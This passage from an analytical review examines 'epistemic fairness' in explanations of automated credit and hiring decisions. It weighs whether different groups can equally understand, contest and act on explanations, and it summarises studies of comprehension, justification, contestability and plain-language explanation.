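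- Framing. A lender can present a refusal as a deficit ("your credit score is insufficient") or as an opportunity (50 more points would change the decision), and people may respond differently.
- Feasibility of the advice. The recommended changes may be the same size on paper but out of reach for some groups because of poverty, location or institutional barriers.
- Comprehension. An explanation of the same complexity may be less informative to people with less education or technical background.
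- Power to challenge. Members of marginalised groups may be less likely to contest a decision because of their social position, even if the explanation gives them good grounds.
- Calibrated trust. Some people may accept explanations too readily, while others dismiss accurate ones, perhaps reasonably if automated systems have discriminated against their group before.

The framing example doesn't isolate the effect of tone, because the two versions also differ in content. Only the second tells the applicant how many points would be enough, so if people acted on it more, the extra fact might be the reason. A proper test would keep the facts the same and vary only the wording.

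The evidence for the comprehension claim also calls for caution. Popoola and Sheppard cite a study by Lünich and Keller as showing large differences in comprehension, but elsewhere in the survey they describe it as a study of how complexity affects perceived fairness. Kaur and colleagues, whom they also cite, studied practitioners who work with explanations, not people whose applications had failed.

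Feasibility, power and trust depend largely on things outside the explanation. Popoola and Sheppard, for example, do not expect better explanations alone to repair trust. A lender could therefore send excellent letters and still fail Axiom 5. Epistemic fairness thus depends on both the explanations and the circumstances in which people receive them, so a measured gap does not by itself show that the letter is at fault.

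For the same reason, it is hard to predict which kinds of explanation will pass. Popoola and Sheppard rate post-hoc methods such as SHAP and LIME as incapable of satisfying Axiom 5, and models simple enough to read directly, such as Ruth's points table, as partly capable. They reason that rules and points are closer to how people think, although these too can rely on knowledge that some groups lack. This is plausible, but they also say that nobody has yet measured epistemic fairness, so the ratings are conjectures. A clear letter based on SHAP scores might be easier to use than a points table.

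### An exact definition

"Equitable" is too vague a word for a test. A more exact definition treats understanding, contesting and acting as separate tasks. For each task t and group g, let s(t, g) be the share of recipients in that group who can do the task with the explanation they received. Explanations are epistemically fair if, for every task t and all groups a and b,

s(t, a) = s(t, b).

The ability gap for a task is the difference between the two shares. The figures in this table are invented.

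| Task | Group A | Group B | Ability gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand: name the main reason for the refusal | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Contest: spot a wrong entry and report it to the right office | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Act: identify a change that would lead to approval and be able to make it | 20% | 50% | −30 points |

Both groups average 50% over the three tasks, so a combined score would be the same for both. But group B is much worse at getting errors corrected, and group A is much worse at qualifying next time.

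The gap in contesting shows why equality might matter in lending after all. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 100 people in each group because of mistakes in their files. If 60 people in group A and 30 in group B are able to contest, and all of them do so and win, 40 people in group A and 70 in group B remain wrongly refused. The bank made the same number of errors in both groups, but more remain uncorrected in group B because the bank relied on applicants to catch them. Raising everyone's ability to contest by the same amount would leave fewer errors uncorrected but would not remove this difference.

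The definition leaves open what counts as ability and whom to compare. It refers to what people can do, whereas a count of complaints records what they did. Popoola and Sheppard blur this distinction when they propose measuring a "contestation rate" but explain it as whether people know how to contest. Someone who knows how but doesn't bother still has the ability, though someone who is deterred by fear of reprisals arguably doesn't. A fair comparison of the ability to contest also includes only people whose decisions contain an error, because otherwise a group with more accurate files would seem less able to find mistakes.

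Anyone designing a test must also decide whether people may get help. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer wrongly labels a treatment "non-routine" and so refuses to pay for it. The patient can concentrate for only a few hours a day, so family and friends must be able to appeal on the patient's behalf. If help counts, Paul's ability includes his sister's, and a test that everyone takes alone would underestimate the gap between him and Ruth. It would also fail to measure the benefit of the free experts that Vredenburgh proposes.

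An explanation can improve two groups' ability equally and still leave them with unequal ability. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of another could find an error without any explanation, and a bank's explanatory letter raises those shares to 60% and 40%. Both groups gain 20 points, so the gap between them is still 20 points. Under this definition, the letter is unfair, although the bank might reply that it helped both groups equally.

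The definition compares whole groups, whereas attribution parity compares only people who are alike in relevant respects. Suppose 80% of people with a degree and 40% of those without one understand a letter, whatever their group. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have degrees, 60% of group A and 50% of group B will understand it. Comparing only people with the same education would remove this gap. But epistemic fairness is meant to take differences in schooling into account, because having less schooling does not make anyone less entitled to a usable explanation.

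Finally, a letter that nobody can understand leaves no gap in ability, so it would be fair on this view. Attribution parity has the same weakness. Equal ability needs a further condition to exclude such letters, such as a minimum level of ability that everyone should reach.

### Who "all recipients" are

Popoola and Sheppard promise equal ability to "all recipients" in one passage and to demographic groups in another. The second promise can be met without the first, because groups can have the same average ability even when the people within them differ. In the invented example below, four groups of equal size receive the same letter, and the table shows the share of each group that understands it.

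| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black recipients | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| White recipients | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| All recipients | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A comparison by race or sex alone can show no ability gap even when Black women do half as well as Black men, and white men do half as well as white women. Popoola and Sheppard raise this problem for the fidelity of explanations, which could be as good for Black people overall and for women overall as for others, but worse for Black women.

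Comparing smaller groups is the obvious remedy, but each group contains fewer people, so chance affects the results more. Popoola and Sheppard move each small group's result towards the average in their measure of how stable explanations are. They give the result of a group of n people a weight of n/(n + λ), where the researcher chooses λ. If λ is 40, the result of a group of 10 has a weight of one fifth. Using this method to measure ability would prevent false alarms, but it would also shrink real gaps most in the smallest groups, where they are already hardest to detect.

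The choice of groups matters as much as their size. Education and reading ability are central to the comprehension claim, but they are not among the traits in the CFPB's notice, so an audit limited to legally protected groups could miss people who struggle to read. If these people are equally common in every protected group, the audit will find no ability gap. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano similarly argue that advice based on what is easiest for the average person favours the majority over minorities and outliers.

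Equality between individuals would avoid the problem of choosing groups, but it is extremely demanding. If each person either can or cannot do a task, equal ability means that everybody succeeds or nobody does. Scoring ability by degree would make this less extreme, but people would still differ for reasons that no explanation could remove. In practice, equal ability has to mean equality between groups, and someone must justify the choice of groups. Protecting people who are worse off than others in their own group then requires another principle.

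### Epistemic injustice and another "epistemic fairness"

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term "epistemic injustice" for wrongs done to people as knowers. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads listeners to believe someone less than they should, for example when they discount an expert because she is a woman. In hermeneutical injustice, a group lacks the shared concepts to make sense of what happens to it. Before the concept of sexual harassment existed, women found it hard to explain what was wrong with behaviour that others dismissed as flirting.

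In *An Epistemic Lens on Algorithmic Fairness*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) apply these ideas to algorithms and add Kristie Dotson's notion of oppressive epistemic systems, dominant ways of understanding the world that cannot account for some groups' experience. One of their examples is translation software that turned "she is a doctor" into "he is a doctor" when researchers translated it into a gender-neutral language and back. In a study of Facebook advertising that they cite, the audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% women. Harms of this kind can occur before any decision or explanation, because people who never see a job advertisement may never apply.

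Popoola and Sheppard deliberately limit "epistemic fairness" to whether people can make equal use of an explanation once a system has produced it. They acknowledge that a system could pass this test while prejudice still shaped which factors it treated as relevant and whose experience it took into account.

The two ideas can overlap when someone contests a decision. Suppose Ruth and Paul both find the outdated debt and send equally good letters, but the reviewer believes only Paul. Ruth has suffered testimonial injustice. There is also an ability gap if "contest" means winning a challenge, but not if it only means making a sound one.

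*The Epistemic Dimension of Algorithmic Fairness* (Villa, Quaresmini et al., 2025) uses "epistemic fairness" in a different sense, closer to Fricker's. It models how new technologies such as electric cars spread as people influence one another. Each person x has a reliability r(x), which is how much others should believe them, and a credibility γ(x, y), which is how much person y does believe them. A social network is epistemically fair if γ(x, y) = r(x) for every pair of people. In the model, a speaker's credibility halves for each group they belong to that faces discrimination, unless the listener belongs to it too. A dark-skinned female engineer with a reliability of 0.8 would therefore have a credibility of 0.2 with a white man.

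This kind of fairness does not require equal credibility, because people who know less about a subject should have less influence on it. Popoola and Sheppard's standard is about using explanations, not being believed, and it makes no exception for people who start out knowing less.

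## The view that explanations are the wrong thing to equalise

The two views described so far differ on what makes an explanation fair, but both focus on explanations. Popoola and Sheppard present their axioms as requirements for any fair explanation system. Some critics think this focus is misplaced. They would rather have institutions justify their decisions, give people evidence of errors, answer to the public or show that they did not discriminate. Defenders of equal ability give all of these critics a similar reply, that people also have to understand and use whatever replaces the explanation. This reply works better against some critics than others.

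### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Ruth learns from her letter that debt counted against her, but not why a lender should care about debt or why the pass mark is 60 rather than 55, so she cannot judge whether the bank was right to refuse her. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) distinguish explanations of how a system reached a result from justifications, which set out the aims and values behind the system. They argue that the people affected need both, and that research on explainable AI has concentrated on explanations.

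They illustrate this with a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Its deployment stopped in 2020. They designed two information sheets for jobseekers. One gives arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm people, and the other lists the ethical principles that were supposed to guide the system. Neither would tell a jobseeker which inputs lowered their rating. The sheets are meant to help people decide whether to object, and to whom.

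A more radical version of this view holds that a good justification makes an account of the model's workings unnecessary. Models often rely on inputs that merely correlate with what matters. Suppose a bank's model favours people who pay their phone bill by direct debit, because they tend to repay loans. Telling Ruth that this input counted against her would not help her judge whether the refusal was correct. Telling her that her debts were large for her income would help more, even if the model never calculated that ratio. On this view, attribution parity measures the wrong thing, because a model can reach the right decisions through odd inputs. The right test is whether the bank has good reasons for its decisions and applies them consistently.

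Reasons that played no part in a decision can hide the ones that did. Suppose a model requires 60 points from one group and 55 from another. A letter citing either pass mark looks reasonable on its own. An auditor who compared many letters would notice the double standard, but Ruth sees only her own. Kolářová and Schmude warn that a justification without an explanation to back it up can satisfy its reader while the system discriminates, so they want institutions to provide both.

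Justifications also do little about errors in the data. A persuasive account of why large debts matter might even make Ruth less likely to check whether hers are as large as the bank thinks.

Defenders of equal ability can add that people also need to be able to understand justifications. Kolářová and Schmude accept part of this point, since one of their design principles is that a justification should be adapted to its recipient. They also note that people more easily accept information that confirms their views. A sheet of arguments for and against takes more effort to read than a list of two factors. An ability gap remains if members of one group can tell whether the bank's reasons apply to them and members of another cannot.

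Kolářová and Schmude assign the main responsibility for checking decisions to institutions rather than to the people affected. They liken relying on individuals to cookie banners, which leave people to protect their own privacy and lead many to give up. Differences in people's ability to understand and contest decisions matter less when institutions catch more of the errors themselves.

### Evidence of error instead of explanations

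Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations give nobody sufficient grounds for overturning a decision. They call a decision normatively contestable if it is wrong about whether the applicant will repay, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the decision the applicant's true data warrant. The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the real probability of repayment for people with true data x and τ is the bank's threshold. The bank approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file. An epistemic error can therefore arise because the model's estimates or the data on file are wrong.

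Freiesleben and colleagues add two weaker levels. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if the model's decision would be wrong for at least one possible applicant very similar to the real one. A model is "somewhere inaccurate" if its estimate is wrong for at least one such applicant, even if all the decisions are right. Neither is enough to overturn a decision, because most models make errors somewhere.

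They claim that common explanations reach only these weaker levels. An explanation shows what the model does, so a recipient can find fault with it only by comparing it with some idea of what the model should do. Freiesleben and colleagues consider three rules of thumb that people might use:

- Nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation can reveal a breach of this rule by describing a nearly identical applicant whom the model would approve.
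- An improvement, such as a higher income, should never count against an applicant. LIME can reveal a breach by showing the direction in which each input moves the estimate.
- Certain facts, such as very large savings, should settle the matter. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision, can reveal that the model treats other facts as decisive.

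Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a conflict between the explanation and a correct rule of thumb implies an error near the applicant, but the error may concern somebody else. They show this with a toy example in which each applicant has a single score between 0 and 1, equal to their real probability of repayment. The threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is twice the score for scores below 0.5, then falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the score rises to 1.

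| Applicant's score | Real probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.49 | 49% | 98% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

An applicant rejected with a score of 0.20 learns that the model would have approved her at 0.26. Two people this similar should get the same decision, so one of the decisions is wrong. The mistake is the approval at 0.26, and her rejection is correct. At 0.60, LIME would show that a higher score lowers the estimate, which is absurd, even though the model's decisions around 0.60 are all correct. Anchors would show an applicant at 0.55 that the model approves everyone with a similar score. That includes a person at 0.49, who should not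 have been approved, but the decision to approve the applicant at 0.55 is correct.

The example proves that a strange explanation does not establish that a decision was wrong, but strange explanations may still be useful as warnings. The decision tree that refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382 classified 68% of applicants correctly in a dataset where 70% were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let this tree grow too complex, as an illustration. When a model is that inaccurate, an absurd counterfactual is a good reason to review the decision.

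They accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversal. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, so the same process could have produced many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose Ruth's bank replaces its points table with a trained model, which refuses her, and then trains ten more in the same way. Of these ten, four approve her and six refuse. Six are wrong if she should get the loan and four are wrong if she should not, so at least 40% of them misjudge her. In general, the probability that a randomly drawn model misjudges an applicant is at least the share that approve or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller.

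This bound is less useful to Ruth than it seems. It stays at 10% whether nine of the ten models approve her or only one does, although nine approvals are a much stronger argument against the refusal. It also describes the training process as a whole, and a particular refusal may be correct even if many other models would have approved her. Disagreement between models therefore seems a better reason to review a decision than to reverse it. The result also assumes accurate data. If all ten models use the same outdated debt from Ruth's file, they could all make the same mistake.

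The second kind of evidence is wrong data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose that people should see the data used about them and be able to test a limited number of other values on the model. Ruth could find the 9,000 dollars of debt, replace it with 5,000 and see that the model approves her. But correcting an error does not always overturn a refusal. If only 2,000 dollars of the debt were out of date, the correction would bring her to 58 points and she would still be refused.

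The third is relevant evidence that the model never considered. Suppose Ruth's file is accurate, 70% of applicants like her repay, and the bank requires 80%. Of those who also have a signed contract for a better-paid job, 85% repay. If Ruth has such a contract, the refusal was correct given her file but is wrong given everything now known about her. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence. They prove that an ideal model with extra information makes, on average, no more mistakes than an ideal model without it.

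Real lenders rarely have a model that takes job contracts into account, so Ruth would have to convince a person that hers matters. The proof also assumes that the extra information is available for everyone, but applicants will mostly submit what helps their own case.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this right may already entitle people to these kinds of evidence, and that an explanation alone does not satisfy it. They concede that training extra models and answering every submission would be costly, but reply that perhaps an institution should not automate its decisions if it cannot support people who want to contest them.

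### Who can use the evidence

Using any of the three kinds of evidence takes some ability. Ruth has to notice the wrong figure, understand what a split between models means or realise that her new contract is relevant. Huang and Grote best support this reply, even though they share many of the doubts about explanations.

In one of Huang and Grote's invented cases, a hospital's model predicts that a man named Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He has good grounds for contesting the prediction if he knows these facts. Huang and Grote conclude that contesting usually takes more specialist and statistical knowledge than recourse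 does.

The same information can also help one person and not another. Employers rejected Kyle Behm after a personality test, but he had reports from earlier jobs showing that his bipolar disorder had not affected his work. Huang and Grote point out that another applicant with the same score and counterfactual might have no such reports.

They agree with Freiesleben and colleagues that explanations are a poor way to find errors in data, since a counterfactual may not mention the incorrect entry. Asking every applicant to confirm their file would be simpler. They disagree about discrimination, where they think a counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race may be enough for a challenge. The conflict is smaller than it appears, because Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside and ask only whether a decision was accurate.

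One counterfactual may not reveal discrimination, however. A model might refuse a woman who would have succeeded as a white man, but not if only her race or only her sex had been different. Checking two traits in every combination takes three counterfactuals, and checking five takes 31. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Without a limit, someone could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private data. They also want caseworkers to help people choose their questions, because people may not know which facts about themselves matter. Similarly, a patient with headaches knows their own habits better than any doctor, but may not know which ones are relevant.

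In making this proposal, they concede much of what defenders of equal ability claim, since people who know what to ask benefit most from a limited number of questions. But some remedies require nothing from the recipient. Ruth would not have to understand or request anything if the bank trained the ten extra models itself and sent every split decision to a human reviewer, or if it checked debts with her other lenders before refusing her. The reply therefore applies only to errors that institutions leave for people to find.

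### Public scrutiny instead of individual explanations

Explanations can also give more power to the institutions that provide them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues this about governments that use machine learning. A correct counterfactual helps people get what they want, but officials or their software choose which of many possible changes to recommend, and recipients cannot examine the reasons for that choice.

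Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what to change if they want to keep their child, such as moving house, stopping drinking or getting mental health treatment. Parents would have little choice but to comply. Human officials make similar demands, but parents can question them in person. Pamuk adds that people who follow such advice make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

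Feature attributions create a different kind of dependence, because most people need experts to interpret them. These experts often work for the companies that built the systems. Pamuk accepts that such transparency is better than secrecy, but thinks it mainly empowers the experts.

Pamuk's alternative is a "system-level justification", in which officials publicly defend what a system is for, which trade-offs they made and who gains or loses from it. When the UK government cancelled the A-level school-leaving exams because of the pandemic, it used an algorithm to assign grades. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. Counterfactual explanations would have encouraged those students to work harder. Because the government had explained its aims, which included limiting grade inflation, the public could connect the losses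 to choices that officials had made. After protests, the head of the exam regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant left their posts.

Publishing technical information does not guarantee this kind of scrutiny. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about a tool that scores the risk of harm to children. Researchers disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and Pamuk argues that officials never defended their choices in a forum that reached the families most affected.

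The Australian welfare case, in which people could correct debt notices once campaigners had publicised the flawed method, also supports Pamuk. But the A-level case had unusually favourable conditions. Students across the country got their results at the same time, could compare them and shared a grievance. Borrowers get their refusal letters separately and rarely know one another. A private bank also does not answer to voters, although a regulator could require it to defend its model publicly. And even an excellent public defence of the points table would not correct the wrong debt in Ruth's file.

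Pamuk acknowledges that public scrutiny works only with an engaged public and an effective way to punish officials. Defenders of equal ability can point out that people also differ in their capacity to follow a hearing, join a campaign or get a journalist's attention, and that those who struggle with a refusal letter may struggle with these too. Still, individual ability matters less here than in contesting a decision, because a successful campaign can also help people who took no part in it. Inequality remains a problem if campaigners have different interests from those who stay silent, but that is a problem of political influence, which better explanations would do little to resolve.

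### Evidence of fairness instead of advice

Popoola and Sheppard's standard requires that people be equally able to act on an explanation. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, denies that institutions owe people any advice on how to act. He adopts a version of liberal egalitarianism that permits institutions to treat people differently only for things that were plausibly under their control. On this view, explanations are valuable to the people affected as evidence of whether a past decision was fair.

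Leben wants counterfactuals that provide two kinds of evidence. Positive evidence shows that a change within the person's control, such as a smaller debt, would have led to approval. Negative evidence shows that changing a protected or irrelevant trait would have made no difference. A lender that used the education of an applicant's parents, or the credit scores of the applicant's friends, would act unfairly even if these predicted repayment. Leben considers feature attributions unnecessary because methods such as SHAP and LIME do not show what would have changed the decision.

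The argument against a duty to give advice relies on a distinction between not wronging people and benefiting them. Refusing someone credit can block access to things everyone needs, such as housing, so the lender must justify the refusal. Once it has, Leben argues, it owes the applicant no more help than it owes anyone else it has not wronged. The explanation "With fewer missed payments in the last six months you would have been approved" is good evidence of fairness, even though the applicant cannot change the past six months.

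In practice, many counterfactuals would serve as both evidence and advice. The distinction also does not help when the data are false, because such evidence is reassuring only if the file is accurate. "With 4,000 less debt you would have been approved" would count as positive evidence that the bank treated Ruth fairly, since people have some control over their debts, even though she had already paid off the 4,000.

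Evidence of fairness is also useful only to people who understand it. Suppose the bank writes to Ruth that her race made no difference. It may have tested this by changing only the race recorded in her file and leaving her postcode the same. Leben suggests altering the features that most closely predict race, which is a better test, but few applicants could tell from the letter which test the bank had run.

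Leben's own account of control also makes the ability to act matter. He holds that people have more control over a change the less it would interfere with their other goals. Paying off 2,000 dollars of debt is easier than paying off 5,000 and changing careers. By this standard, a counterfactual about savings is better evidence of fairness towards Paul, if he has money to spare, than towards Ruth, whose rent leaves her nothing to save. If the changes that a model rewards are regularly harder for one group, its refusals are harder to justify to that group, whatever the letters contain.

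Leben's account concerns fairness to individuals, and he does not conclude that groups must have equal ability. He acknowledges that fairness to individuals can conflict with equality between groups. In 2019, the median wealth of Black families in the United States was about 24,000 dollars, compared with 188,000 for white families. A lender that judged everyone by the same financial standards would probably refuse Black applicants more often, and those it refused would often find it harder to qualify later. Popoola and Sheppard would count that difficulty as a failure of epistemic fairness. For Leben, it would make a refusal unfair only if the standards relied on things outside the applicant's control, so the disagreement depends on how much control people have over their wealth.

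## Do people understand the same explanation equally well?

The case for equal ability depends on the factual claim that people in some groups can be less able than others to use the same explanation. Understanding comes first because someone who misreads a refusal letter is unlikely to contest the refusal or act on it successfully. Popoola and Sheppard write that an explanation's complexity interacts with people's education to produce "dramatically different comprehension rates", but the study they cite did not find this. More recent experiments suggest that a reader's background can affect understanding, but provide little evidence about protected groups.

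### Tests with right and wrong answers

Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, tested 410 human-resources managers in Germany. Each manager first saw a screen from software that ranks job applicants, which the researchers had recreated from a real product. The manager then saw the screen again with one of three explanations added:

- a simplified feature attribution, which marked the important features without showing how much each one counted;
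- a counterfactual explanation;
- a list of the general criteria behind the model's rankings.

After each screen, the managers judged five statements about it, for example that the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell".

Kalff and Simbeck also asked the managers to rate their own knowledge of AI and divided them into three levels of "AI literacy". The table shows the average number of correct answers out of five, before and after the researchers added the explanation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

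| Explanation added | Low AI literacy | Medium AI literacy | High AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| Counterfactual explanation | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| General criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The gap between managers with high and low AI literacy depended on the type of explanation. Only managers with high AI literacy did significantly better with the attribution, and they got 0.87 more answers right with it than those with low AI literacy. Managers with low AI literacy did worse with the counterfactual. Everyone did worse with the list of criteria, and the high and low groups scored about equally badly.

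The large gain from the attribution is probably exaggerated. The managers who gained this much started with the lowest score in the table, only slightly above the 1.67 correct answers expected from random guessing. Kalff and Simbeck assigned managers to explanations at random, so they expected similar starting scores and suggest that the difference may be due to chance. People who score unusually low on one test tend to score higher on the next, even without help. But these managers also finished with the highest score in the table, so their low starting score is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

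The declines in the other rows are also uncertain. Every manager saw the screen without an explanation first, and no comparison group saw that screen twice, so some managers may have done worse the second time because they were tired or bored. Kalff and Simbeck also tested whether results changed within each literacy level, rather than whether they changed more at one level than at another.

Self-rated AI literacy may also be a poor measure of knowledge. Before the researchers added any explanation, managers who rated their AI literacy high scored lower in all three rows than those who rated it low. Kalff and Simbeck suspect overconfidence. The participants were also people who use such software to evaluate others, whereas epistemic fairness concerns the people being evaluated.

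Even if the gap between literacy levels is real, it might produce only a small gap between protected groups. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B have high AI literacy, and the rest have low. If people at each level scored as the managers at that level did with the attribution, group A would average 2.92 correct answers and group B 2.74. The gap between the groups is 0.17 answers, a fifth of the gap between the literacy levels, because the groups' shares of people with high literacy differ by only 20 percentage points. A gap between groups is large only when understanding the explanation depends strongly on people's backgrounds and the groups' backgrounds differ a lot. Language is a more likely cause of large gaps than AI literacy, since most members of some groups may have a first language other than the one in the letter.

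In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested people more like those who receive refusal letters. Most of their 316 online participants had little familiarity with AI or with applying for a higher credit limit. They saw explanations of how a model scored applications for a higher credit-card limit, then answered ten questions about two new applicants. Each explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

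Participants who received only a feature attribution correctly answered 67.6% of the first kind of question, such as which two factors had the biggest impact on the score. But when the attribution could not answer a question, they recognised this only 28.7% of the time and otherwise chose an answer it did not support. One such question was what single change would bring the applicant's score to 50, which is close to what many refused applicants want to know.

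Xuan and colleagues report no comparison by education, age or first language, so their results do not show whether some groups make this mistake more often. But people in the study could answer questions about what an explanation displays correctly and still seriously misunderstand it. An ability gap could therefore be absent from those questions and appear in questions that test for misunderstanding.

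### What people say they understand

Self-ratings are easier to collect than test scores, but they can misrepresent how well people understand an explanation. In Kalff and Simbeck's experiment, when the screen included the list of criteria, managers with medium or high AI literacy rated it higher on qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness but answered fewer questions correctly. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot raised the share of correct answers by about 27 percentage points among people who saw a feature attribution, but did not significantly change how easy they said the attribution was to understand. If one group is more confident than another, comparing self-ratings could hide an ability gap or create the appearance of one.

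This is a problem for the survey's main source on education, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Academic Performance Prediction* (Lünich and Keller, 2024), which measured only self-rated understanding. Lünich and Keller showed each of 1,047 students in Germany one of four versions, chosen at random, of a decision tree for predicting whether a student would drop out. The tree was either simple, with two levels of decisions, or more complex, with up to five, and the text below it gave its accuracy as either 65% or 95%. The students then rated how well they understood the explanation and how fair they considered the prediction.

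The students noticed the difference in complexity, rating the simple trees about 4.2 on a five-point scale for being straightforward and the complex ones about 3.4. Yet simplicity had only a small effect on how well they thought they understood the explanation. The standardised coefficient was 0.08, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The students also found the simpler trees slightly fairer, while the stated accuracy made no significant difference.

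Lünich and Keller recorded each student's subject and degree, but their reported models do not compare students by either. Such a comparison would still have left out people who left school early, because all the participants were in higher education. Lünich and Keller warn that complex explanations could favour students with a background in computer science. They present this as a reason to study simplicity, and call for research on how students' attributes affect comprehension. The survey, however, presents their concern as a finding.

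The study's strongest result is partly due to overlap between its survey questions. Students who thought they understood the explanation were much more likely to consider it fair in the sense of being well explained, with a coefficient of 0.69. But one of the three statements used to measure this kind of fairness was that the reasons for the prediction were understandable.

Research on perceived fairness is extensive but provides little evidence on whether people understand the same explanation equally well. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. These studies measured whether people considered algorithmic decisions fair, not whether they understood them. Almost all the data came from Western democracies, and 23 of the studies took place in the United States.

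The survey's other source on comprehension is a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, which it describes in two ways. One passage describes a study of how practitioners from different educational backgrounds interpret rules. Another describes a study of how they interpret charts of SHAP scores, in which non-experts mistook a factor's importance for proof that it causes the outcome. Xuan and colleagues describe the participants as data scientists and the finding as widespread misuse of tools for interpreting models. If data scientists misunderstand these tools despite their technical training, there is reason to expect that refused applicants will have difficulties too. But a study of data scientists cannot show whether applicants with less schooling have more difficulty than those with more.

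### Framing and trust

Popoola and Sheppard also claim that a letter framed as a deficit affects people differently from one framed as an opportunity, and that this can disadvantage some groups. They cite a 2008 review by Winterbottom and colleagues of research on whether information presented as a story, such as one patient's experience of a treatment, influences decisions. Neither version of the letter is a story, so the review is at best indirect evidence about deficit framing. The claim about groups would also need evidence that the same change in wording affects one group more than another.

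The claim about trust has a similar problem. Popoola and Sheppard cite a 2022 study by Angerschmid and colleagues as showing that calibration, meaning how well trust matches accuracy, varies between demographic groups with different experiences of automated systems. Lünich and Keller cite the same study as evidence that explanations improve perceived fairness and trust. An increase in trust does not show good calibration, because people may also come to trust wrong explanations more.

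Better evidence comes from experiments that give people both correct and misleading explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that trust differed less between the two among younger users than among older users. Younger people may therefore be worse at telling them apart, contrary to the common expectation that they handle new technology better. Still, contesting a decision usually requires identifying what is wrong with the explanation, and a person can distrust a misleading explanation without being able to do that.

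### Plain language

If people struggle with explanations, institutions could write them more simply. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts discussing explanations under EU data-protection law expected ordinary bank customers to struggle with one rule-based format, which a participant called "too difficult for a random bank consumer". They suggested adding text in natural language. Their expectation is an informed guess, because the study did not test any customers.

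People who are asked to use plain language may not produce it. In *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors*, Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues (2025) asked 124 graduate students to explain a hypothetical device that uses machine learning to detect an eye disease in people with diabetes. The audience included patients and nurses. The students had taken two lectures and a lab session on explanation methods, and the task was meant to take about eight hours.

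Abba Omar and colleagues randomly gave the students different versions of a policy to follow. Every version called for plain language. The longer versions also required text for untrained users to be non-technical and at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13). Most students handled the technical software well, but the researchers judged most of the explanations ineffective and largely incomprehensible to non-technical readers. The longer versions led some students to include more information but did not generally improve the quality of the explanations.

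The researchers attribute this partly to a failure to imagine what the audience needed. They judged the explanations themselves rather than testing them with patients, and a bank could hire professional writers, who might do better. Still, the result suggests that regulators who require clear explanations may achieve little if the people writing them cannot tell which parts are unclear.

Plain language can also solve only part of the problem. It should help most when difficult words or sentences prevent people from understanding. In that case it could narrow the gap, since people who already understood the original would gain little from it. It would help less with the mistakes that Xuan and colleagues found. However simply a bank words a feature attribution, it does not contain the change that would get an applicant approved. If the bank wants applicants to know this, it has to add a counterfactual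 explanation or state clearly that the attribution is not advice.

The managers' lower scores with counterfactuals and general criteria suggest that adding information also has risks. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people's understanding of explanations in a loan task varied significantly with the type they received. A letter that is harder to read could therefore be more useful than a plain one if it gives a more suitable type of explanation.

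### Explanations in conversation

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can answer a recipient's own questions. Xuan and colleagues first tried an ordinary version with nine people, but further explanations from a dashboard and the chatbot did not reliably correct their misunderstandings. Someone who wrongly thought one explanation answered their question could keep that interpretation even after seeing a second, more suitable explanation.

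They therefore designed a chatbot that deals with the misunderstanding first. It works in four steps:

1. A language model identifies what the person is trying to find out.
2. It checks this against a prepared description of what the current explanation can and cannot show.
3. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot tells the person why.
4. It then provides an explanation that can answer the question.

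Separate software calculates the explanations, so the language model does not have to invent any numbers.

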